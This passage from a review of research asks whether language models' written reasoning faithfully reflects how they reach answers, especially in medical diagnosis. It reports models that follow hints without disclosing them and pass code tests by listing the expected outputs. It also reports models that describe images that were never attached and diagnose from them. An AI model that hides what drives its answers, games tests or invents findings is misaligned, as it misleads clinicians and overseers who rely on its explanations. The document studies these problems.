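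With ordinary GRPO, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its traces seldom mentioned the guessed number. All four methods raised the mention rate substantially. Overall accuracy levelled off near 75% for ordinary GRPO and most of the methods. Only CoT Gradient had much higher accuracy on problems with a wrong guess, so it seems to have made the model rely less on the guess as well as mention it more often.

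The mention rate is a weak measure of disclosure because it counts any trace that contains the guessed number. When the professor is right, a trace that works out the answer properly will contain that number too.

A further test is more convincing. The researchers altered the guessed number either in the prompt or in the trace, by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it at random. They then compared how far each change moved the answer probabilities:

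score = (effect of the trace − effect of the prompt) / (effect of the trace + effect of the prompt)

Effects of 0.6 for the trace and 0.2 for the prompt would give a score of 0.5. Under ordinary GRPO, the score became increasingly negative, meaning the answer depended more on the number in the prompt. With Update Mask, Gradient Mask and CoT Gradient, it stayed near or above zero. FACT improved it less consistently. This is evidence that the training changed what the answer causally depended on, but the model may simply have copied the professor's number into its trace and then into the answer.

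### Code repair and general mathematics

The same thing may have happened when Jia and colleagues trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters to repair faulty programs. The reward depended on passing tests that the models could see. Under every method, the models learned to pass nearly all of these tests by listing the test inputs with their expected outputs, which fails on new inputs. The smaller model passed only about 32% of hidden tests.

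The traces almost never revealed the trick with ordinary GRPO or Gradient Mask, but they often did with the other three methods. In the published example, the prompt warned against the trick, and the trace disclosed it only by writing out the list that the model then repeated in its answer. This is valuable because a reader could spot the problem, but the equivalent for a diagnosis would be a trace that names the disease without giving the real reason for choosing it.

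In the last experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general mathematics without any hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. They tested only CoT Gradient against ordinary GRPO because the two attention-masking methods needed too much computation at this scale. The two methods produced similar accuracy without hints and similar rates of following wrong hints. But under ordinary GRPO, traces that followed a hint became less likely to mention it as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the rate of explicit mentions stayed stable, and the rate of implicit mentions levelled off at around 90%. This result is the most relevant to diagnosis because developers will rarely know in advance which cues a model may exploit.

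### Hiding the case when the model answers

A stricter approach is to hide the question once the model has written its trace. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained one model to answer from the text of its trace alone and another to answer with the question still visible. They damaged the traces, for example by deleting or replacing characters, and compared how much accuracy each model lost.

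| Test | Accuracy, question visible | Accuracy, trace only | Extra accuracy lost by the trace-only model after damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 63.3% | 57.1% | 5.3 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 43.3% | 42.3% | 11.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.6% | 79.9% | 25.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 68.7% | 55.5% | 4.4 |

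Hiding the question barely lowered scores on addition but lowered them by 13 points on MMLU, the test most like a medical exam. It made the MMLU answers only slightly more sensitive to damage to the trace. Part of the drop in scores may come from the 150-token limit on those traces, since the model had to fit everything relevant about the question into a short text. A diagnostic model would face the same difficulty with a long patient record.

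Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a milder restriction in *CASE*. They fine-tune the model on ordinary traces and on three altered sets of examples. In one set, the trace argues for a different answer, and the model learns to give that answer. In another, the question contains a misleading cue, but the trace and the answer stay the same. In the third, the question is missing. When the trained model answers, a mask blocks its attention to the question but not to the answer options.

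The table shows how much each part contributed for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge.

| Version | Accuracy | Answer changed when dots replaced the trace | Answer changed when the question changed but the trace did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 2.8% |
| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 0.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the mask, and much of that follows from the mask's design, because a model that can see neither the question nor a real trace has little to go on except the answer options. Training alone reduced the direct effect of the question but barely changed the result with dots.

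The mask also leaves an indirect route from the question to the answer. A model that has read the words "language clinic" may carry that information in its internal states while it writes about atrophy, and the answer can still draw on those states. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such influence as passing through the trace, but a doctor who reads the trace can't see it. When the researchers deleted the question and kept only the trace's words, accuracy fell by about one point, so on these science questions the words contained nearly all the information the model needed.

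### CARE, a medical version

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, apply a related idea to medical questions, some with images. Their model, based on the medical model Hulu-Med-7B, makes eight attempts at each question. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three of these checks, and otherwise 0:

- The answer is correct.
- The output is neither too predictable nor too improbable for the model. Its average loss per token must lie between the 20th and 90th percentiles of recent outputs.
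- The model gives the same answer again when it sees only the trace, without the original question.

The last check is meant to catch correct answers with inconsistent or inadequate reasoning. If a trace supports Alzheimer's disease but the answer is the semantic variant, the model will probably answer "Alzheimer's disease" when it is given only the trace, and the attempt gets no reward. GRPO then uses these rewards as usual. The system also stores the successful attempts and trains on them again, giving more weight to those that are less predictable to the model.

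| Training | PMC-VQA (medical images) | MedQA | MMMU-Med (images and text) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 73.5% | 51.4% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.2% | 73.8% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| CARE without the trace-only check | 67.5% | 74.2% | 52.1% | 64.6% |
| Full CARE | 68.2% | 75.0% | 53.0% | 65.4% |

The trace-only check raised accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but its effect on the reasoning seems much larger. Three experts examined traces for 500 MedQA questions that both trained models had answered correctly. They judged that 45.0% of the traces from ordinary GRPO relied on shortcuts, meaning that the reasoning did not justify the answer or leaned on statistical associations. They judged 86.2% of CARE's traces valid. At most 55% of the ordinary GRPO traces could have been valid, so the gain was at least 31 points.

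#### Consistency or causal dependence?

CARE's trace-only check removes the question and keeps the trace as the model wrote it. This shows that the trace is sufficient for the answer, but not that the model used it when the question was visible. Zhou and colleagues describe the check as imitating a causal intervention on the trace, but an intervention would require changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

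The language-clinic explanation would easily pass the check, because its argument from the atrophy leads to the same diagnosis as the clinic's name. A trace that just stated the diagnosis could pass too. *CARE* argues mathematically that the check removes shortcuts, but it defines a shortcut as a trace from which the answer does not follow, so the argument does not cover these cases.

The check therefore mainly tests whether the trace and the answer are consistent. It is fairly demanding, since it also rejects traces that are too vague to support an answer. It rejected 48.5% of correct attempts at the start of training and 15% by the end. Zhou and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the model had moved from guessing to sound deduction. It could also mean that the model had learned to state its answer more clearly in the trace, which the reward encourages.

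Simpler rewards can produce a similar gain in consistency. *CLARity* (2025) reports that the trace agreed with the answer in 76.9% of correct responses after ordinary reinforcement learning and in 96.5% after training with a consistency reward. *MedAD-R1* (2026) notes that this kind of reward checks only whether the reasoning and answer agree, and adds a reward for reasoning that the medical image supports.

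The best evidence that CARE changed what the model's answers depend on comes from another experiment, which added irrelevant symptoms and other noise to MedQA questions. Performance fell by 13.3% for the original model, 15.3% after ordinary GRPO and only 3.8% after CARE. The answers had evidently become less sensitive to misleading details, but this doesn't show that the relevant details influenced the answers through the trace. Researchers could test that by replacing the trace with one that supports another disease while keeping the case visible.

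### When the answer depends on a bad trace

The trace may be false even if the answer depends entirely on it. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked every step in school-style mathematics problems of increasing length. Among correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% for problems with 15 operations, 7.5% for 20 and 31.6% for 23. Training on clean traces still improved accuracy on long problems, so traces can help a model without being valid. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that models trained on corrupted traces consistently wrote invalid traces but outperformed models trained on correct ones.

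A model that can pass information only through its trace could, in principle, develop a private code that people would find hard to interpret. Viteri and colleagues penalised drift from the original model's language to discourage this. They also found that other models, including the much older and smaller GPT-2, could use the trained model's traces to predict answers to school mathematics problems. This makes an elaborate code unlikely, but they had not yet tested whether people understood the traces. They also point out that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a trace to fit it.

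The results from arithmetic may not carry over to diagnosis, which often depends less on written steps. A model that recognises a disease immediately can make its answer depend on the trace just by writing the disease's name early in it. The professor's guess was also a single number, which is easy to look for in a trace. The influence of a clinic's name, or of a habit of wording in one hospital's reports, may not show up in the trace as anything so easy to find.

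Closing the direct path could also make some diagnoses worse. If the trace places the atrophy on the right when the MRI report places it on the left, a model that can reread the report may still give the correct diagnosis, but a model that can use only its trace would repeat the error. The second model's explanation would be more faithful, and a doctor who compared it with the report could find the mistake, but a patient whose doctor did not check would be worse off.

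## Diagnosis from images and speech

The system by Zamai and colleagues converted each scan into a written report for the language model. Other models take a scan or recording directly as input. Their explanations are still text, so they may describe findings that the model did not detect in the scan or recording.

In the dementia case, a model that receives the scan itself might report atrophy of the left temporal lobe only because the referral mentions trouble finding words. The scan does show the atrophy, so a neurologist would find the explanation correct and well grounded. But the model did not base the finding on the scan, and it might write the same sentence about a patient whose temporal lobe is healthy.

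To judge whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to test whether the scan affected the stated reasoning as well as whether the reasoning affected the answer. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), an audit of models that judge speech, points out that earlier audio studies mostly tested only whether the answer follows from the stated reasoning, which a model can pass even if its reasoning misdescribes the sound.

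### Findings from images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. On average, the models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing. The researchers noticed no difference between these descriptions and the models' descriptions of real images.

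Four models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on standard image benchmarks after the researchers removed the images, with medical benchmarks at the high end. Guessing explains part of this, since a model that normally scores 80% on a four-option test would keep almost a third of its accuracy by chance. But a small text-only model, fine-tuned on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, beat both the leading image models and radiologists on unseen questions from the same benchmark. Its explanations were comparable to the reference ones, so a model can learn to write convincing radiology explanations without seeing the images.

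*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) tested newer models. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached and gave the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 sometimes diagnosed a disease or a benign condition in all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at most 3% of replies for any combination. For a 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole", Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. In 62 of those, Claude's reasoning stated that there was no image, but Claude still gave the diagnosis. When the prompt said "skin lesion" instead, Claude always declined to diagnose.

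In one reply, Claude gave the diagnosis as sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". Demographics probably did influence the diagnosis, since the model had little else to go on besides the patient's description, but the "classic pattern" cannot be a faithful reason because there was no pattern to see.

### Dementia from recorded speech

Wang, Rezaii and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Need Reasoning to Classify Dementia from Speech?*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to recognise dementia from a speech recording and its transcript. They used two datasets, ADReSS and LEADS. ADReSS has people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. LEADS, a study of early-onset Alzheimer's disease, also includes people whose cognitive impairment has another cause. LEADS has more than 300 participants, with an average age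 of 57.

Their method, DeTAiL, has three stages:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash receives the transcript and the correct diagnosis and writes a rationale for it, citing evidence such as repeated words or missing parts of a story. The student model then learns by SFT to produce the rationale and the diagnosis without seeing the label.
2. GRPO rewards the student for a correct diagnosis and the right format.
3. The researchers feed the case and a rationale into the trained model and average the internal states of its last layer. A small classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from this average.

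The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), in percent. With two groups, the AUC is the chance that the model scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Version | ADReSS | LEADS: impaired or healthy | LEADS: Alzheimer's or other impairment | LEADS: all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.6 | 77.0 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
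| SFT, apparently without rationales | – | 83.1 | 53.7 | 72.0 |
| SFT on rationales | 88.9 | – | – | – |
| GRPO alone | 86.3 | 81.7 | 59.9 | 73.1 |
| SFT on rationales, then GRPO | 90.5 | 86.2 | 60.9 | 77.2 |
| Classifier on the untrained model's internal states | 88.9 | 94.4 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| DeTAiL with the model's own rationales | 93.6 | 91.3 | 86.3 | 84.7 |
| DeTAiL with Gemini's rationales | 92.4 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 86.1 |
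| Older speech and text models combined | 94.1 | 96.3 | 89.1 | 81.9 |

On ADReSS, SFT on rationales followed by GRPO did better than either alone. On LEADS, the same combination helped separate impaired from healthy people, but every version trained to write its answer was worse than the untrained model at telling Alzheimer's disease from other impairments. The LEADS results varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 27 points across the ten test splits.

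#### Information that the written answers did not use

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal states contain information about dementia that is missing from its written answers. On ADReSS, the classifier scored 88.9 using the internal states of a model whose written answers were no better than chance. That comparison is a little unfair, because the classifier had learned from labelled patients and the model had not. Once the model had also learned from them, its written answers did about as well as the classifier.

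LEADS provides better evidence. The classifier on the untrained model's states scored 94.4 for impairment, while the model's written answers scored only 86.2 after SFT and GRPO.

#### When rationales helped and when they did not

Adding rationales and training raised the classifier's score by 4.7 points on ADReSS. On LEADS, it lowered the score by about 3 points for distinguishing impaired from healthy participants and by 3 to 4 points for distinguishing all three groups, but raised it slightly for distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from other impairments.

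The results were more favourable to DeTAiL when training and testing used different datasets. Trained on LEADS and tested on ADReSS, DeTAiL scored 82.3 and the classifier on the untrained model scored 78.2. With the datasets swapped, the scores were 85.3 and 77.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain classifier overfits to details of one dataset and that rationales make the internal states more transferable. But DeTAiL also uses a model trained with SFT and GRPO, so the extra training may account for some or all of the gain. A fair test would compare two classifiers on the same trained model's internal states, one with the rationale in the input and one without.

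The quality of the LEADS rationales may explain why they did not help more. To protect patients' privacy, Gemini received only automatic transcripts, not the recordings, but its instructions included a line for acoustic evidence. It could write that there was no clear cue, but anything else it wrote about the sound of the voice was a guess. A student model trained on such rationales can learn to describe sounds that its teacher had no access to. *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in audio models generally, which tend to reason about text instead of sound, and attributes it to SFT on reasoning from text-based models.

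The labels also leaked into Gemini's rationales. When the researchers gave the classifier rationales that Gemini had written after seeing the correct diagnosis, it separated impaired from healthy people perfectly, with an AUC of 100. They take this as a sign that the rationales agree with the labels. But none of their classifiers reached perfect separation from the recordings and transcripts alone, so some of the information must have come from the labels, even though the researchers had told Gemini not to mention them in its explanations.

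#### Which explanation goes with the diagnosis

In DeTAiL, the small classifier makes the final diagnosis, which can differ from the answer the language model wrote after its rationale. Even when the two match, the classifier uses an average of internal states across the whole input. The rationale may have affected that average, but a reader can't tell how much or which of its statements mattered.

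Wang and colleagues found that diagnoses were correct most often when the rationale mentioned repeated words or self-corrections, and least often when it mentioned the coherence of the story. This pattern could help a doctor decide when to be sceptical, but it doesn't show that the patients repeated words or that repetition influenced the diagnosis. The researchers warn against treating the rationales as faithful clinical explanations without further validation.

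### What a classifier on internal states can show

A classifier like the one in DeTAiL is a probe, a small model trained to extract information from a larger model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, those states contain the information, but the larger model may still not use it when generating an answer.

A probe that detects dementia from a model's internal states does not show that the model used the same signs of dementia in its diagnosis, or that its rationale describes them. For any recording, the internal states may well also reveal whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A probe could learn to detect this, but that would not show that the model bases its dementia diagnoses on sex.

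*MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) found the same gap in models that answer questions about medical images. Averaged over three benchmarks, Gemma-4B's written answers were right 57.1% of the time, while a probe on its internal states was right 79.5%. Unlike the model, the probe had up to 1,000 labelled examples to learn from. Some of the gain may come from learning how the benchmark's questions are built, which was enough for the text-only model in *Mirage* to beat radiologists. Training another probe on the same questions without their images would show how much of the gain comes from this.

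Researchers could test whether a model uses the information by shifting its internal states in the direction that the probe associates with dementia and checking whether the written diagnosis changes. Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a similar test on the choice to call a tool.

### Editing the reasoning of image models

Researchers can also test an image model by editing its written reasoning, but the answer may change only because the model defers to any text it receives. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish whether LLaVA-Med and MedGemma use their reasoning or just defer to text. They tested each model on 1,000 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. Their main results cover about half of these, mostly yes-or-no questions.

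GPT-4o-mini changed one clinical detail in each model's reasoning, for example from an enlarged heart to a normal one, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the model in several ways. In some versions, they included it in the prompt, labelled as evidence. In another, they put it in place of the model's own reasoning and let the model write only the answer.

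| How the model received the edited text | LLaVA-Med: answer changed | MedGemma: answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| As evidence, with an instruction to rely only on it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, with a plain grey image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| As evidence, without the instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| As a senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| As a medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |
| As "your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |
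| In place of the model's own reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

Rewording the text without changing any clinical detail altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the content of the edits caused most of the changes.

The instruction to rely on the evidence made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but it accounted for 9 of MedGemma's 56 points. MedGemma also followed text attributed to the senior radiologist slightly more often than text attributed to the student, so some of its changes were deference. LLaVA-Med treated the two sources alike and was least likely to follow the text when the prompt described it as the model's own finding. Putting the same text where the model's own reasoning would go changed about four times as many answers, so telling a model that it wrote the text is a poor substitute.

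Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on most of these questions. The results show that the answer usually follows whatever text is in the reasoning section, but they are weaker evidence about what produced the original answer, as with the instructions that Hao and colleagues inserted into traces. LLaVA-Med also often ignored the requested format, so the researchers had to separate its answers from its justifications. When it gave the answer first, the justification can't have produced that answer.

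The reasoning was also very short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is one sentence saying that it is, changing that sentence is almost the same as changing the answer. Choosing between four types of dementia would be a harder test.

#### Left and right

The models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the answer the edit implied in only 17% of these cases and MedGemma in 47%. When the edits changed whether a finding was present, the rates were 86% and 74%. The left-right figures come from only 29 and 38 questions, but both models showed the weakness.

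This matters for the dementia case because atrophy on the left suggests the semantic variant. A trace might include the correct side even though the answer hardly depends on it. A doctor would have no reason to suspect this, and averaging over all kinds of edits would hide it.

Both models followed the edited text more often when the scan was replaced with a grey image, so the scan had some influence on their answers. But the experiment starts from reasoning the model has already written, so it doesn't show whether that reasoning came from the scan.

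### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning in seven models on five sets of medical image questions. Reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons and raised it by less than 0.1 points in the other. The average loss per model ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 for the medical model Hulu-Med. On general image questions, reasoning helped Qwen3-VL, the only model with reported results.

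One proposed explanation is that the model first describes the image in words and then relies more and more on that description as it reasons. If it describes a subtle lesion wrongly at the start, the later steps build on the mistake. A direct answer skips the description. In support of this explanation, blurring, blacking out or removing the images reduced accuracy more when the models reasoned in writing than when they answered directly.

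The wording of the prompt may also explain the last result. The prompt for direct answers instructed the model to give a single word or phrase, which encourages a guess even without an image. A model that reasons at length may detect that the image is missing and decline to answer, which counts as wrong. Extended thinking can also raise accuracy, both with and without images, as Asadi and colleagues report for the four leading models they tested.

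#### Telling the model where to look and what is there

Wu and colleagues tried two remedies that need no further training. One adds the coordinates of a box around the relevant region to the prompt, and the other adds a description of the image from an expert-level model. They tested both on SLAKE, the only one of the five benchmarks that provides such boxes.

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct answer, both remedies | With reasoning, both remedies |
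|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The remedies removed the disadvantage of reasoning in three models. Reasoning's leads over direct answers, which the researchers call a reversal, were only 0.1 to 0.2 points, too small to mean much. Still, the gains support the idea that perception was limiting the models, since better information about the image helped reasoning more than it helped direct answers.

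When the prompt includes an expert description, though, the task becomes much like the dementia task with written MRI reports, because the model can take its findings from the description without using the scan. Wrong boxes and descriptions sharply reduced accuracy, so the models follow them. An explanation could then be faithful to the description and still repeat all its mistakes. An advantage of the written description is that a doctor can check it against the scan separately from the reasoning.

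#### Reinforcement learning and the image

Under GRPO with an outcome-only reward, a model can earn the reward without using the image if the question contains enough clues. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a version trained with GRPO on medical image questions. On 400 test questions, accuracy with the image rose only from 56.5% to 58.8%, while accuracy without it rose from 34.5% to 54.8%.

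When the researchers supplied a blank image instead of none, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 46.3% after GRPO, and the advantage of the real image over a blank one barely changed (13.0 points before training and 12.5 after). Much of the jump in accuracy without an image may therefore have come from the trained model being more likely to answer when no image was attached, rather than from GRPO teaching it to answer from the question.

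Zafar and colleagues also trained a model with an extra reward for changing its answer when they swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. The model reached 63.3% accuracy with the real image. But when they scrambled the image, it kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model, so it is doubtful that the reward made its answers depend more on what the image shows.

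### Explanations that radiologists prefer

Zhu, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained DeepMedix-R1 to link its reasoning about chest X-rays to regions of the image (*Toward Clinically Explainable AI for Medical Diagnosis*). After SFT on about 350,000 examples, the model learned from 3,900 reasoning traces that GPT-4.1 had written with access to the correct answer. GRPO then rewarded correct answers, the right format and "grounded" reasoning. The grounding reward counts the coordinates in the trace and penalises any that fall outside the image. It does not check whether the region shows the finding, so a box around healthy lung gets the same reward as a box around the disease.

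Four physicians compared its reasoning on 210 cases with that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it started from.

| Physicians' judgement | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepMedix-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps relevant to the answer | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Steps that describe the X-ray correctly | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 77.3% | 85.9% |
| Preferred for its description of image details | 22.9% | 77.1% |
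| Preferred overall | 25.8% | 74.2% |

The physicians preferred DeepMedix-R1 by almost three to one, although its reasoning steps were not correct more often. Completeness may explain some of the preference. Better answers may also explain some of it, because the overall rating included how well the reasoning led to the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues say the ratings confirm the model's interpretability and clinical usefulness. The ratings are good evidence that the explanations are plausible, but about a quarter of the steps were wrong, and nobody tested whether the marked regions influenced the answers.

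The comparison also can't show how reinforcement learning affected the reasoning, because the physicians did not rate the model from just before GRPO.

### Accuracy at other hospitals

A model may learn to rely on something peculiar to one hospital, such as a marker on its X-rays, and never mention it in its explanations. Testing the model on images from other hospitals can expose this reliance. Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on ChexReason in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*. They made ChexReason by training MedGemma-4B on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, first with 2,000 rationales that Gemini 2.5 wrote when given the correct labels, and then with GRPO on 1,000 other images.

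They tested it on images from Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH test covers nine of the 14 CheXpert categories. The middle column shows the average of the published Stanford scores for those nine.

| Macro-F1 | Stanford, all 14 categories | Stanford, the nine shared categories | NIH, nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
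| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

GRPO raised the Stanford score by 23% but lowered the NIH score by 19%, erasing the NIH gain from SFT. Berger and colleagues infer that the model learned principles that hold across hospitals from the teacher's rationales, and that GRPO then fitted it to the peculiarities of a benchmark. They recommend that developers with few resources use careful SFT rather than aggressive reinforcement learning.

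The contrast between the Stanford and NIH results is weaker than it seems, because about 90% of GRPO's gain on the Stanford images came from the five categories that the NIH test leaves out. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from lung opacity. On the nine shared categories, GRPO added only 0.01. Both SFT and GRPO left the model worse than the original MedGemma on the Stanford images.

The decline on the NIH images may come from the labelling scheme rather than the new hospital, and Berger and colleagues attribute it to the scheme. Stanford was also a new hospital for the model, but its labels follow the same scheme as the training data, while the NIH labels follow a different one. A model could describe an NIH image correctly and still lose points because the two schemes have different thresholds for a finding.

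Other work suggests that gains from reinforcement learning can carry over to new data. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* reports that rewarding a model for the quality of its chest X-ray reports gave lasting improvements across institutions. *X-Ragent* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to use image tools. It scored 16.6 points higher than its starting model on a held-out benchmark, though the tools and its other training may account for part of the gain.

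For ChexReason, radiologists could relabel the NIH images using the labeling scheme from training. If the model still did worse after GRPO, researchers could compare its reasoning traces from before and after GRPO to see whether it had started to describe the images wrongly. If the descriptions were still correct but the answers were wrong, the model would probably be relying on something it did not write down.
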